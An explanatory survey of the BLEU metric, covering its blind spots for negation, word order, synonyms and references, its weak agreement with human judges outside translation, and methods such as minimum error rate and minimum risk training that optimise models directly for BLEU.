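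Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, measured how replacing words changes BLEU across a whole test set. They treated one set of human-written image captions as a system's output and scored it against four other sets, which gave a BLEU score of 19.95. Replacing every "people" with a placeholder lowered the score by 0.42 points, and replacing every "a" lowered it by 10.75. This difference is almost entirely due to frequency, since "a" made up 16.7% of the words and "people" 0.61%. For each 1% of the words replaced, the score fell by about 0.6 points for "a" and 0.7 for "people", even though only the loss of "people" makes a caption unclear. Changing every "woman" to "man" lowered the score by about 0.3 points.

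How often systems get a negation wrong depends on the source language. Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *It's not a Non-Issue*, checked translations into English from the 2018 and 2019 WMT competitions, looking only at sentences whose reference contained a negation. The output had a glaring error related to the negation in 17.2% of these sentences from Turkish, 11.0% from Lithuanian, 8.3% from Russian, 7.5% from German and 2.7% from Finnish. The reference for one Turkish sentence was advice not to run for public office if you can't take heat from voters. In the best system's output, the advice for that case was "you're a candidate for state duty".

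Hossain and colleagues concluded that BLEU was the least suitable of three metrics for sentences with negation, but their evidence is weaker here than on the errors themselves. BLEU agreed less with the judges' ranking on sentences with negation in seven of 14 translation directions and more in five. Only 10–20% of the source sentences contained a negation, so the rankings for those sentences rested on far fewer ratings and would have been less stable with any metric.

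An obvious repair is to give important words more weight. Babych and Hartley (2004), in *Extending the BLEU MT Evaluation Method with Frequency Weightings*, tried this on 100 French news texts. Of the four systems with human ratings, the judges placed Candide, an early statistical system, second for fluency and last for adequacy. BLEU placed it second. Babych and Hartley therefore weighted each word by a formula from search engines:

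weight = (1 + log tf) × log(N / df)

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the text, N is the number of texts, and df is the number of texts that contain the word. When translating one sentence, Candide and the rule-based system Systran matched the same number of words, but two of the words differed. Systran matched "heads" (of companies) and "confrontation", with weights of 4.6 and 5.9, while Candide matched "case" and "had", with weights of 3.7 and 0.6. Recall computed with such weights followed the judges' adequacy ratings more closely than BLEU did, though four systems are too few to establish this.

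Such weights help with names and events but make the tablets example worse, because they discount common words that can reverse a sentence's meaning. A word that occurs in all 100 texts gets a weight of log(100/100), which is 0, and "not" occurs in nearly every long text. The variant of BLEU that Doddington designed for NIST also favours rarer n-grams. Later versions of METEOR, a metric that accepts synonyms and different forms of a word, give less weight to function words such as "the" and "not". Saadany and Orăsan found that METEOR gave Twitter's reversed curse 0.91 and the correct translation 0.99.

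### Word order

BLEU checks word order only within runs of up to four words and does not check where in the sentence each run occurs. Callison-Burch and colleagues used this limitation to estimate how many rearrangements of a sentence would score at least as well as the original.

Take a candidate of k words. It has k − 1 pairs of neighbouring words, and b of these pairs occur in a reference. Cut the sentence at each of the other k − 1 − b pairs. This leaves k − b blocks, and k − b blocks can stand in

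(k − b)! = (k − b) × (k − b − 1) × … × 1

different orders. Moving the blocks keeps every word and every matching pair, so the 1-gram and 2-gram precisions cannot fall. The same holds for longer runs. A matching 3-gram or 4-gram consists of matching pairs, so none of the cuts goes through one. The length is unchanged too, so the brevity penalty stays the same. The full BLEU score can therefore only stay level or rise, if a new order happens to create a match.

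"Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research" uses an example from a 2005 translation about a prisoner on his way to Miami. The sentence has 18 words, counting punctuation marks, and 10 pairs of adjacent words that also appear in a reference translation. Splitting the sentence wherever a pair doesn't match gives eight blocks: "Appeared calm", "when", "he was", "taken", "to the American plane", a comma, "which will" and "to Miami, Florida." These blocks can be put in 40,320 orders without losing a matching pair. One order begins "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm" and scores no lower than the original.

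The number of orders shrinks as a candidate gets closer to the reference. Candidate A in the tablets example has eight words and six matching pairs, so it splits into two blocks, which can be put in only one other order, "take the tablets with milk the patient must". Candidate B, with one matching pair, has 5,040 orders. BLEU therefore constrains word order least in translations worded differently from the reference, including good ones.

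Working systems don't shuffle their output at random, and Callison-Burch and colleagues called the argument theoretical. But a program that searches for a high score can exploit the difference between matching words and preserving meaning. *12 Critical Flaws of BLEU* reproduces a test by Smith and colleagues (2016), who let a program use the reference to find translations with higher BLEU scores. For a German sentence about measures that partially undermine American democracy, the program produced "the democratic system in this sense, the measures partially undermine the american". With punctuation marks counted as words, this scores about 0.58, while the ordinary system's clumsy but more readable output scores about 0.21. No system has the reference when it translates a new text, so the test shows what the formula permits rather than what users would normally see.

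### Correct wording that the references lack

Candidate B fails for the opposite reason. Its "should", "swallow", "these" and "pills" are all acceptable, but the reference translator chose other words, so each counts as an error. Each one also breaks up the longer matches around it, so a few synonyms spread through a sentence can leave no matching 3-gram. BLEU gives a synonym no more credit than a random word. Callison-Burch and colleagues pointed out that replacing two unmatched words in their Miami example, "when" and "taken", with "black" and "helicopters" would not lower the score.

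They also found a case in real output from the 2005 NIST evaluation. In the reference translation, Iran's foreign minister, Kharazi, would boycott a conference. One system's translation had Kharazi "will not attend", which is right, and the two judges gave it 5 and 4 out of 5 for adequacy. Another translation never mentioned the boycott, and the judges gave it 3 and 2. BLEU rated the two almost the same because they matched the reference about equally well. The bad translation matched more single words (27 against 24) and more pairs (20 against 19), both matched the same number of 3-grams, and the good one matched slightly more 4-grams (12 against 10).

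Common sentence openings cause the reverse problem, because they match even when the rest of the sentence has a different meaning. *Polly Want a Cracker* (2019) compared the question "what would happen if you hired two private detectives to spy on each other?" with other questions. One about the earth colliding with a black hole also began "what would happen if" and scored between 0.20 and 0.25, while a real paraphrase that began "would i be able to hire two private investigators" scored between 0.15 and 0.20. In general, though, questions with higher scores were closer in meaning.

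Human translators also lose points when their wording differs from the references. Caglayan and colleagues took a Chinese–English test set of 1,357 sentences with four human translations and scored each translation against the other three. The human translations averaged 38.2, while Google Translate's output, scored against the same groups of three, averaged 41.8. Google Translate probably scored higher because it chose the most common wording more often, and common wording is the most likely to appear in another translation. Its higher score is not evidence that it translated better than the professionals.

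Exact matching is harsher in languages that pack more into each word. Even in English, B gets no credit for "patients" because the reference has "patient". A Turkish verb has endings for tense, subject and often negation. Hossain and colleagues give the example "Ben seni unutmadım" ("I have not forgotten you"), in which the syllable "ma" in the verb means "not". The candidate "Ben seni unuttum" ("I forgot you") means the opposite, while "Ben seni unutmamıştım" ("I had not forgotten you") only shifts the tense. Both match two words out of three, so they get the same score.

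Chinese, Japanese and Thai put no spaces between words, so the score also depends on how the program splits the text. The tablets sentence in Chinese could be 患者不得用牛奶送服药片. Without its third character, 不 ("not"), it says that the patient has to take the tablets with milk. If the program treats each character as a unit, this reversed sentence scores 0.75 against the correct one. If it splits the text into words, 不得 ("must not") is a single unit that doesn't match, and the score is 0.54. Splitting into characters helps with paraphrases, because related words often share a character and get partial credit, but it also makes one wrong character a smaller share of the sentence.

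### References that favour literal translation

BLEU compares a translation only with the reference, which can be less specific than the source. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) is a collection of 36,476 test cases for metrics, many of which exploit this. In one, a German manager fires "die Bäckerin", a female baker, but the English reference has only "the baker". The candidates "the female baker" and "the male baker" each add one word to the reference in the same place, so BLEU must give them the same score. In another, the German source is a question about broth, the reference has "stock", and the candidates have "vegetable stock" and "penny stock". Amrhein and colleagues focused on accuracy errors because these can be dangerous in medical and legal text, and they advised metric developers to rely more on the source and less on overlap with the reference.

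A reference can also be accurate and still favour one style. Translators tend to follow the source phrase by phrase, which leaves traces of its word order and vocabulary, known as translationese. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, suspected that such references reward systems that translate just as literally. They tested this on 22 systems and 1,997 sentences from the 2019 English–German competition. Professional linguists rewrote the German reference and were told to change as much as possible, using synonyms and different sentence structures, while keeping the meaning. In an earlier trial, linguists who had not been told to change as much as possible made only small edits, which barely affected the scores.

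With a paraphrased reference instead of the standard one, the best systems' BLEU scores dropped from about 44 to about 15 because far fewer n-grams matched, but BLEU's ranking of the systems moved closer to the human ranking. Kendall's tau between the two rankings rose from 0.72 to 0.79 on the 2019 data and from 0.75 to 0.91 on the 2018 data. The 2019 gain amounts to about eight more pairs of systems in the right order out of 231, but it mattered most among the best systems. Facebook's system, which the judges rated highest, came sixth of the top seven with the standard reference. With the paraphrased reference it came first, and the other six followed in the judges' order, with two ties.

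Freitag and colleagues then compared three systems of their own. The first learned only from human translations. The second passed its output through another model that rewrote it as more natural German. The third used back-translation, meaning it also learned from ordinary German text paired with machine translations of that text into English.

| System | Human rating (0–100) | BLEU, standard reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
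|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With rewriting | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

With the standard reference, BLEU gave the highest score to the system that the judges liked least. With the paraphrased reference, it ranked the systems in the same order as the judges, but by margins of only 0.2 points. The large errors in the standard-reference scores are stronger evidence than this agreement. A researcher who relied on those scores would have dropped two methods that improved the translations.

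The matching n-grams help explain the difference. For Facebook's system, the 4-gram that most often matched the standard reference was ", sagte er ." (", he said."), with 28 matches. A translation gets this match by keeping the English sentence structure. The paraphrased reference removed most of these easy matches. Its most frequent matches included "Wheeling, West Virginia" and "Erdbeben der Stärke 7,5" ("7.5 magnitude earthquake"), with only three each, and these phrases carry information that any correct translation needs.

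Judges gave the paraphrases a lower adequacy score than the original reference, 81.8 against 85.3, although Freitag and colleagues thought that raters might find freely worded translations harder to assess. All these results come from one language pair. The researchers also paid linguists to rewrite a whole test set, and hardly any ordinary BLEU score uses a reference of this kind.

### When the errors average out

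Papineni and colleagues expected such errors to cancel out over a whole test set if translators with different styles wrote the references. They found some evidence for this when they chose one of four references at random for each of 40 news stories and their five systems kept the same ranking. They concluded that a large test set with one reference per sentence could be enough, as long as several translators had contributed. Doddington scored six commercial Chinese–English programs against four different pairs of references. Changing the references moved all the scores up or down together and left the programs' ranking largely unchanged.

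The errors cancel out only if they affect all systems about equally, as they tend to do for two versions of one system. But in the comparison of three German systems, the one with back-translation lost points for natural wording throughout the test set, so adding more sentences in the same style would only have increased confidence in the wrong ranking.

Adding references often helps less with paraphrases than one would expect. If a second reference matched Candidate B exactly, B would score 1, but A's score would also rise, from 0.61 to 0.69, because the new reference would be the same length as A and the brevity penalty would disappear. More references can add matches for a wrong translation but never remove any. Doddington found no significant gain in agreement with judges from using more than one reference. Freitag and colleagues found that all four of their references together gave a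 tau of 0.75, lower than the 0.79 from one paraphrased reference alone. The n-grams that matched the paraphrases mostly matched the standard references too, so the standard wording still decided the result. Outside translation, *BLEUBERI* (2025) reports that adding references written by language models did improve BLEU's agreement with human preferences among answers to instructions.

Rare errors with serious consequences barely change BLEU, because the score averages over the whole test set. Suppose a test set has 1,000 sentences of 20 words, and a system has the n-gram precisions and score of 20.8 from sacreBLEU's example. If 15% of the sentences contain a negation and the system starts dropping one negation in ten, 15 translations now mean the opposite of the source. Each lost "not" removes at most one matching 1-gram, two 2-grams, three 3-grams and four 4-grams. Even if all of these had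 matched before, the score would fall by only about a third of a point. Kocmi and colleagues estimated in 2024 that one system's lead over another must be more than twice that large before human judges agree with it even 60% of the time.

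## Does BLEU agree with people outside translation?

BLEU agrees with human judges much less closely in most other tasks than in translation. Papineni and colleagues wrote at the end of their 2002 paper that they believed BLEU could be adapted to summarisation and similar tasks, which also turn a given text into a new one. Researchers later used it to evaluate summaries, chat replies, simplified sentences, program code and descriptions of data. In his review, Reiter found mostly poor correlations between BLEU and human evaluations of text generated from data, both for whole systems and for single texts. Six more correlations in the review came from other tasks, and five were low. Only one paper compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people did a task using the text, and all its correlations were low or negative.

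A translation has to convey what the source says, which limits how much two good translations can differ. Many other tasks have no such limit. BLEU should therefore agree best with people where few different outputs are acceptable and the references cover most of them.

### Summaries

The one high correlation in Reiter's review comes from Graham (2015), *Re-evaluating Automatic Summarization with BLEU and 192 Shades of ROUGE*. Graham used data from DUC-2004, an evaluation of summarisation systems. Judges estimated how much of a human summary's content each machine summary covered, and graded the machine summary's language on seven criteria. Graham averaged the two ratings and compared the result with BLEU and with 192 variants of ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, which also counts shared words.

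BLEU had the highest Pearson correlation with human ratings, 0.797, but its lead over the best ROUGE variant (0.786) was not significant. The worst variant had a correlation of only 0.293. BLEU correlated more strongly with the content ratings (0.944) than with the language ratings (0.642). Its overall correlation of 0.797 is only medium by Reiter's limits, but it rose above 0.90 when Graham combined the ratings with a geometric or harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower rating, usually the one for content.

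BLEU agreed with people much less on newer summaries. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) asked experts to rate summaries that 16 neural models from 2017 to 2019 had produced for 100 news articles. The researchers also scored each summary against 11 references using automatic metrics, then calculated Kendall's tau between each metric's ranking of the systems and the experts'.

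| Measure | Coherence | Consistency with the article | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE on single words | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| METEOR | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Length of passages copied from the article | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

A tau of 0.07 means BLEU put about 54% of pairs in the experts' order, hardly better than chance. The metric in the last row uses no references, yet it did better than BLEU on all four qualities.

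Tau is usually lower than Pearson's coefficient on the same data, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable, but that can't explain a result so close to zero. A likelier reason is that the older systems produced worse summaries. Fabbri and colleagues cite earlier work that found that metrics agree with one another on summaries of the quality common in the older competitions but differ widely on better ones. *Towards Human-Free Automatic Quality Evaluation of German Summarization* (2021) also reports no significant correlation between BLEU and an expert's ratings of how informative summaries were.

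### Replies in a conversation

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one person asks what to do tonight and a friend suggests a movie. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A program's reply welcomes the idea and mentions a new film about Turing. This reply makes sense, but it shares no words with the reference, so its BLEU score is 0.

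Liu and colleagues tested BLEU on replies to 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 technical support chats about Ubuntu. Each conversation had five possible replies: one by a person, one drawn at random from another conversation, and three from programs. The analysis used ratings from 23 volunteers, who scored how well each reply fitted the conversation from 1 to 5. The Spearman correlation between smoothed BLEU and the ratings was 0.34 on Twitter and 0.12 on Ubuntu, where it was not significantly different from zero. When the volunteers were split at random into two groups, the groups' ratings had a correlation of about 0.95, so the task was clear.

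Even 0.34 probably overstates how much BLEU detected. Only four replies scored noticeably above zero, and the tiny values that smoothing adds determined the order of the rest. When BLEU counted runs of at most two words, the Twitter correlation was 0.36, but it fell to 0.20 after Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words. Length also affected this two-word version, which averaged 0.074 for Twitter replies close in length to the reference and 0.042 for the others, although the volunteers rated the two groups about equally.

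Giving credit for synonyms did not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues also tried three metrics based on word embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar uses. Their correlations with human judgements on Twitter were only 0.21 to 0.23. These metrics can give credit for a paraphrase of the reference, but a good reply may have a different meaning. The study covers only 100 replies per source and does not test how BLEU ranks whole systems.

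### Text generated from data

Some systems turn a list of facts, such as a restaurant's name and price range, into a sentence. For *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017), Novikova, Dušek and colleagues collected 2,460 such outputs from three systems and three datasets about restaurants and hotels. Three crowdworkers rated each output from 1 to 6 for informativeness, naturalness and overall quality. The highest correlation between any word-based metric and these ratings was 0.30, for single-word BLEU and informativeness, with one system on one dataset. For another system's sentences about hotels, no word-based metric correlated above 0.10 with any of the three ratings.

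The metrics were better at detecting bad sentences than at ranking good ones. Correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5 for outputs with low informativeness ratings, but barely reached 0.2 for the rest. Low ratings made up at most 7% of the data. Crowdworkers gave the top rating of 6 to "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello". The reference was "the donatello has internet", and the word-matching metrics averaged 1.4 on the same scale. BLEU also ignores the system's input data, which the later metric PARENT takes into account.

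Novikova and colleagues concluded that metrics are reliable for whole systems, but their evidence is thin. Each dataset had outputs from only two systems. The word-matching metrics scored the more informative system higher on all three datasets, the more natural one higher on two, and the one with better overall quality higher on only one.

### Simplified sentences

A common way to simplify a long sentence is to split it into shorter ones. Sulem, Abend and Rappoport (2018), in *BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification*, had four people split 359 sentences. Native speakers then rated these versions and the output of several systems on 70 of the sentences. The Spearman correlations between BLEU and the ratings, by system, were:

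| Systems compared | References | Grammar | Meaning | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 that never split sentences | 8, without splits | 0.61 | 0.89 | −0.59 |
| The same 7, plus the human splits | 8, without splits | 0.26 | 0.13 | −0.42 |
| 6 that mainly split sentences | 4, with splits | 0.57 | 0.11 | −0.70 |

With so few systems, none of the three simplicity figures is significant at the 5% level. But with a single reference, the first two became −0.81 and −0.60, both significant.

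One of the seven "systems" copied the original sentence unchanged. Against eight references, the copies scored 94.6 BLEU and the human splits averaged 73.0. Yet the judges thought the splits lost little meaning, rating them 4.70 out of 5 for preserving it, against 5.00 for the copies. BLEU seems to have measured mainly how little a system changed the original. Among the seven systems, its correlation with closeness to the original was 0.82. On individual sentences, closeness to the original, which can be measured without references, predicted the meaning ratings better than BLEU did (0.66 against 0.43).

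### Do fewer acceptable outputs or more references help?

The number of acceptable outputs explains some of these results. Weather forecasts use a small set of fixed phrases, and Novikova and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which NIST's variant of BLEU had a correlation of 0.96 with ratings of forecast language but no correlation with ratings of content. Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to do better on sentences that express given facts than on free conversation, and asked for a test. On the restaurant and hotel sentences, which express given facts, the correlations were no higher than on Twitter. The comparison isn't quite fair, because most of those sentences were good, while Liu and colleagues had chosen replies of very mixed quality.

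Adding references does not reliably make BLEU agree better with people. Of the three restaurant and hotel datasets, the metrics did best on the one with two references per item, while the other two averaged 5.35. Novikova and colleagues suspected that with many references almost anything matches, though the datasets also differed in the kinds of sentence they contained. Some references contained mistakes, such as "does not allow childs", and a system could gain points by repeating them. In text simplification, going from one reference to eight raised the score for copying the original sentence from 59.9 to 94.6, probably because each phrase of the original survived in at least one reference. BLEU did not favour simpler output even when the references split sentences.

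BLEU's agreement with people seems to depend on whether the references resemble good outputs more than bad ones. In simplification, an unchanged sentence is a bad output, but nearly every reference resembles it. For conversation systems, Liu and colleagues cite a 2015 study that had people rate several reference replies and used the ratings as weights. This variant, deltaBLEU, correlated weakly to moderately with human judgements, while ordinary BLEU did not correlate strongly even with several references. *BLEUBERI* reports that extra references did help for chatbot answers.

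These studies of summaries, conversation, data-to-text generation and simplification date from 2015 to 2021, before large language models became the usual way to produce such text. Newer systems rarely write the garbled sentences that BLEU detects best, so its agreement with human judges may be lower on their output.

### Program code

A program can be written in many ways, and one wrong character can break it. Suppose a function should return True for even numbers, and the reference is `return n % 2 == 0`. If each symbol counts as a word, `return n % 2 == 1` gets a BLEU score of 0.76, although it gives the wrong answer for every whole number. `return not n & 1` is always right, but it scores 0 because it shares no pair of neighbouring symbols with the reference.

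In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, a language model trained on public code, and HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They computed BLEU for Codex's programs and checked which ones passed the tests. The scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher. Chen and colleagues illustrated this with plots for four random problems but did not report a correlation coefficient.

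In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues (2022) compared metrics with human ratings. Programmers rated short Python answers to 472 questions from Stack Overflow, a programming help site, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem). The table shows these ratings, converted to a scale of 0 to 100, alongside scores from BLEU and ChrF, which matches runs of characters instead of words.

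| Model | Human rating | BLEU | ChrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.7 | 12.4 | 17.5 |
| TranX | 26.7 | 28.6 | 28.3 |
| TranX with extra training data | 35.2 | 31.5 | 31.1 |
| The same, choosing the best of several answers | 40.1 | 33.1 | 32.7 |
| Codex | 59.9 | 33.0 | 42.8 |

BLEU scores ranked the first four models in the same order as the graders did, but didn't show the large lead that the graders gave Codex. One likely reason is that the TranX models were trained on the dataset's own answers, while Codex was given only three examples. Systran, the rule-based translation program, was at a similar disadvantage when BLEU was used to compare it with systems trained on parliamentary text.

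Five models give only ten pairs to compare, so Evtikhiev and colleagues created more by replacing 1% to 30% of a model's answers with better or worse ones. Over about 3,300 pairs, BLEU scores disagreed with the graders in 18% of cases, and ChrF scores in 8.5%. In most of the BLEU disagreements, the graders' ratings differed significantly but the BLEU scores did not. Even when one model had a significant lead of 5 to 10 BLEU points, the graders' ratings did not confirm it in 12% of pairs.

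On a second dataset, where models wrote code for cards in the game Hearthstone, BLEU disagreed with the graders in 45% of pairs. Nearly all the programs follow the same template, but this narrow format did not make BLEU reliable, perhaps because good and bad programs both match the template. The test was also hard, because all the compared models came from two originals of similar quality. CodeBLEU, a variant that also compares the structure of programs, disagreed with the graders even more often, in 62.5% of pairs.

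Researchers now usually evaluate code by running it. Of nine papers from 2016 to 2020 that Evtikhiev and colleagues list, eight used BLEU. The list's newest system, AlphaCode (2022), was evaluated on programming contest problems instead. According to *MATCH* (2025), HumanEval is widely used, and researchers have translated it into 18 other programming languages. The usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes all the tests for a problem. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating n programs, counting the c that pass, and averaging this over all problems:

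pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen programs fail. If 20 of 200 programs pass, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is about 66%. Codex had a pass@1 of 28.8% on HumanEval.

Tests don't need a reference that resembles every correct program, but someone has to write them for each kind of task. They also give no credit to programs that are almost correct. Evtikhiev and colleagues give the example of two programs meant to remove empty entries from a dictionary. One needs only a small correction and the other is useless, but both fail. The researchers therefore expected similarity metrics to remain useful for weaker models and for tasks without tests.

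## How is a model trained to raise its BLEU score, and where can that go wrong?

Developers use BLEU to compare finished systems, but they can also train a model to write text that scores higher on it. This takes special methods because the usual way of training a translation model depends on a gradient, and BLEU does not have one.

### Next-word training and exposure bias

A translation model usually learns by predicting human translations one word at a time. The model reads the source sentence x and the first words of the reference, and gives each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training lowers this loss:

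loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the t-th word of the reference. Suppose the reference is "the patient must not take the tablets with milk", and after "the patient must" the model gives "not" a probability of 49% and "take" 51%. A tiny change in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, might raise "not" to 49.5%, which would lower the loss for that word from 0.713 to 0.703. Because the loss responds to tiny changes, a program can compute its gradient, which shows how to change every parameter so that the loss falls fastest.

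BLEU changes in jumps as the model's probabilities change. A model that always writes the most likely word leaves out "not" whether its probability is 49% or 49.5%, so the output and its BLEU score of 0.61 stay the same. When "not" becomes more likely than "take", the output changes and the score jumps to 1. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined.

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave two reasons to train on BLEU anyway. First, next-word training scores single words, while researchers evaluate whole texts. Second, next-word training causes exposure bias, because the model always continues correct human text in training but has to continue its own text in use. If it begins the tablets sentence with an odd word, it hasn't been trained to continue from there, and one mistake can lead to more.

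An earlier remedy mixed some of the model's own words into the text it had to continue, but still used the reference's word at each position as the target. Ranzato and colleagues pointed out that this can train the model to repeat a word. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the next target is the reference's fifth word, "walk", so the model learns to write "walk" twice.

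Next-word training shares one of BLEU's faults, since it also treats the reference as the only right answer. After "the patient", it lowers the probability of "should" because the reference has "must". But training on BLEU rewards the complete sentence "the patient must take the tablets with milk", which next-word training never does.

### Minimum error rate training

The method that made BLEU a common training target avoided gradients altogether. Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, designed it for the statistical systems of the time, which assembled translations from phrases and ranked the results by a weighted sum:

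score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_M h_M

Each h is a feature of the candidate, such as its length, how probable its phrases are as translations of the source phrases, or how common its word sequences are in the target language. Each w is the weight of that feature. Minimum error rate training keeps the features fixed and looks for the weights that give the highest BLEU score on a development set, usually about a thousand sentences that the system has not learned from.

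Neubig and Watanabe (2016), in *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, a survey, explain how the search works. The system lists its best candidates for every sentence, and the program then varies one weight by an amount γ. Each candidate's score is a straight line in γ. The survey gives an example with four candidates for one sentence, here called W to Z:

| Candidate | Score | Ranks first when γ is |
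|---|---|---|
| W | 2.5 − 0.8γ | below 1.67 |
| X | 2 − 0.5γ | 1.67 to 3.33 |
| Y | 1 − 0.2γ | 3.33 to 3.75 |
| Z | −0.5 + 0.2γ | above 3.75 |

The system's output for this sentence changes only at the three crossing points, so the program needs to check only one value of γ in each range. It finds the crossing points for every sentence, adds up the n-gram counts in each range, and gets the exact BLEU score of the whole development set for every possible γ. It does this for each weight, makes the change that raises BLEU most, and repeats the search. When no change raises BLEU, the system translates the development set again with the new weights and adds the new candidates to its lists.

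The search can get stuck on weights that are better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so developers start it from several random points, and two runs can give noticeably different systems. Even so, Neubig and Watanabe found that 80% of the systems at WMT used this method in 2011 and 63% in 2014. It works for a small number of weights but not for a neural network with millions of parameters.

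### REINFORCE and the mixed schedule

For neural networks, researchers replaced the score of the single best output with an average over possible outputs. Smith and Eisner (2006) had already proposed this for statistical systems. Each output's BLEU score is fixed, but its probability changes smoothly with the parameters, so the average does too. If r(y) is the reward for output y, the expected reward and its gradient are:

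R = Σ P(y | x) r(y)

∇R = Σ P(y | x) r(y) ∇log P(y | x)

The second line follows from the first because the gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P. The reward enters only as a number, so training does not require its gradient.

Both sums run over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰ texts of ten words, so the program has to estimate the sum from samples. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, has the model write an output at random according to its own probabilities, scores it, and moves the parameters in this direction:

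(r(y) − b) ∇log P(y | x)

The baseline b is an estimate of the model's usual reward. Subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged but makes individual updates less erratic. Suppose the baseline is 0.30 and the model writes "the patient must take the tablets with milk". The difference is +0.31, so the update makes every word of that sentence more likely in its place. This includes the "take" straight after "must", because the reward is for the whole sentence and doesn't measure each word's contribution.

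Ranzato and colleagues never got REINFORCE to work from an untrained model. Such a model in effect chooses among about 10,000 words at every step, compared with about 50 for one of their trained language models, and almost nothing it writes receives a reward. Their solution, MIXER, begins with ordinary next-word training and then gradually applies REINFORCE to more of each sentence, starting from the end. If the step is three words, the model first gets "the patient must not take the" from the reference and writes only the last three words. In the next stage it writes the last six, starting at the position of "not", and in the last stage it writes the whole sentence. Mixing the two kinds of training without this gradual schedule was not enough when the model started from scratch.

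### Minimum risk training

Ranzato and colleagues used REINFORCE with one sampled output per sentence. In *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015) sample many outputs and train the model to give the better ones more probability. The risk is the expected loss, and the loss is usually 1 minus smoothed BLEU or minus smoothed BLEU, which are equivalent for training. Their example compares four models on a sentence assumed to have only three possible translations. The table gives each translation's score and the probability that each model assigns to it.

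| Translation | Score | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Expected score | | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

Model 1 gives the highest probability to the worst translation. Model 3 ranks all three correctly, and Model 4 does better still because it puts more of its probability on the best one. Training shifts a model's probabilities from those on the left of the table toward those on the right.

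Real sentences have far too many translations to list, so the program samples a set S, removes duplicates and works only with that set:

risk = Σ Q(y) × loss(y), with Q(y) = P(y)^α / Σ P(y′)^α

Both sums cover only the translations in S. The exponent α controls how much the model's probabilities affect each translation's weight. Shen and colleagues set it to 0.005, so a translation to which the model assigns 1,000 times the probability of another gets only 1.035 times the weight. At α = 0.1 it would get twice the weight, and that setting sharply lowered BLEU on their Chinese–English development set. They drew 100 samples per sentence and always added the reference to S. *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) used the same α with 20 samples. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) still used the method, to study automatic metrics.

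Shen and colleagues started from a model that next-word training had brought to its best BLEU score, because starting from a random model took much longer. The extra work per sentence slowed training moderately, to 13,000 batches of sentences an hour from 20,000 in ordinary training.

### The proof that minimum risk training misses its target

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) proved that minimum risk training can converge to parameters that don't maximise the expected reward, even though the method looks like an approximation of maximising it. Their counterexample is a model with three possible outputs and a single parameter θ between 0 and 0.5.

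| Output | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | θ | 1 |
| b | 2θ² | 0 |
| c | 1 − θ − 2θ² | 0.5 |

The expected reward is

R(θ) = θ + 0.5(1 − θ − 2θ²) = 0.5 + 0.5θ − θ²

The slope of the expected reward is 0.5 − 2θ, which is zero at θ = 0.25. The expected reward is highest there, at 0.5625, so a correct method would stop at that point.

Now let minimum risk training draw two outputs at a time, with α = 1. For each pair, it rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1, computes the average reward with those weights, and follows the slope of that average. At θ = 0.25, the possible samples are:

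| Sample | Chance of drawing it | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| a and c | 31.3% | +0.73 |
| b and c | 15.6% | −0.78 |
| a and b | 6.3% | −0.89 |
| The same output twice | 46.9% | 0 |

The average of the slopes, weighted by their probabilities, is +0.05, so training keeps raising θ past the best value until the slopes cancel out near 0.295. The rescaling causes this error because an update on a and c ignores b, whose probability also rises with θ, and samples that contain b are too rare to make up for it. REINFORCE doesn't have this problem because its average update is the true gradient.

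In this example, the expected reward at 0.295 is 0.5605, only 0.002 below the maximum. Choshen and colleagues note that if θ is a suitable function of another parameter, training can stop arbitrarily far from that parameter's best value. The proof shows that minimum risk training isn't guaranteed to maximise BLEU, but it doesn't show how much reward a real translation model loses. Choshen and colleagues also saw a possible advantage in comparing samples only with one another, since words outside the sample then don't lose probability, and learning may be faster.

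### One GRPO step on the tablets sentence

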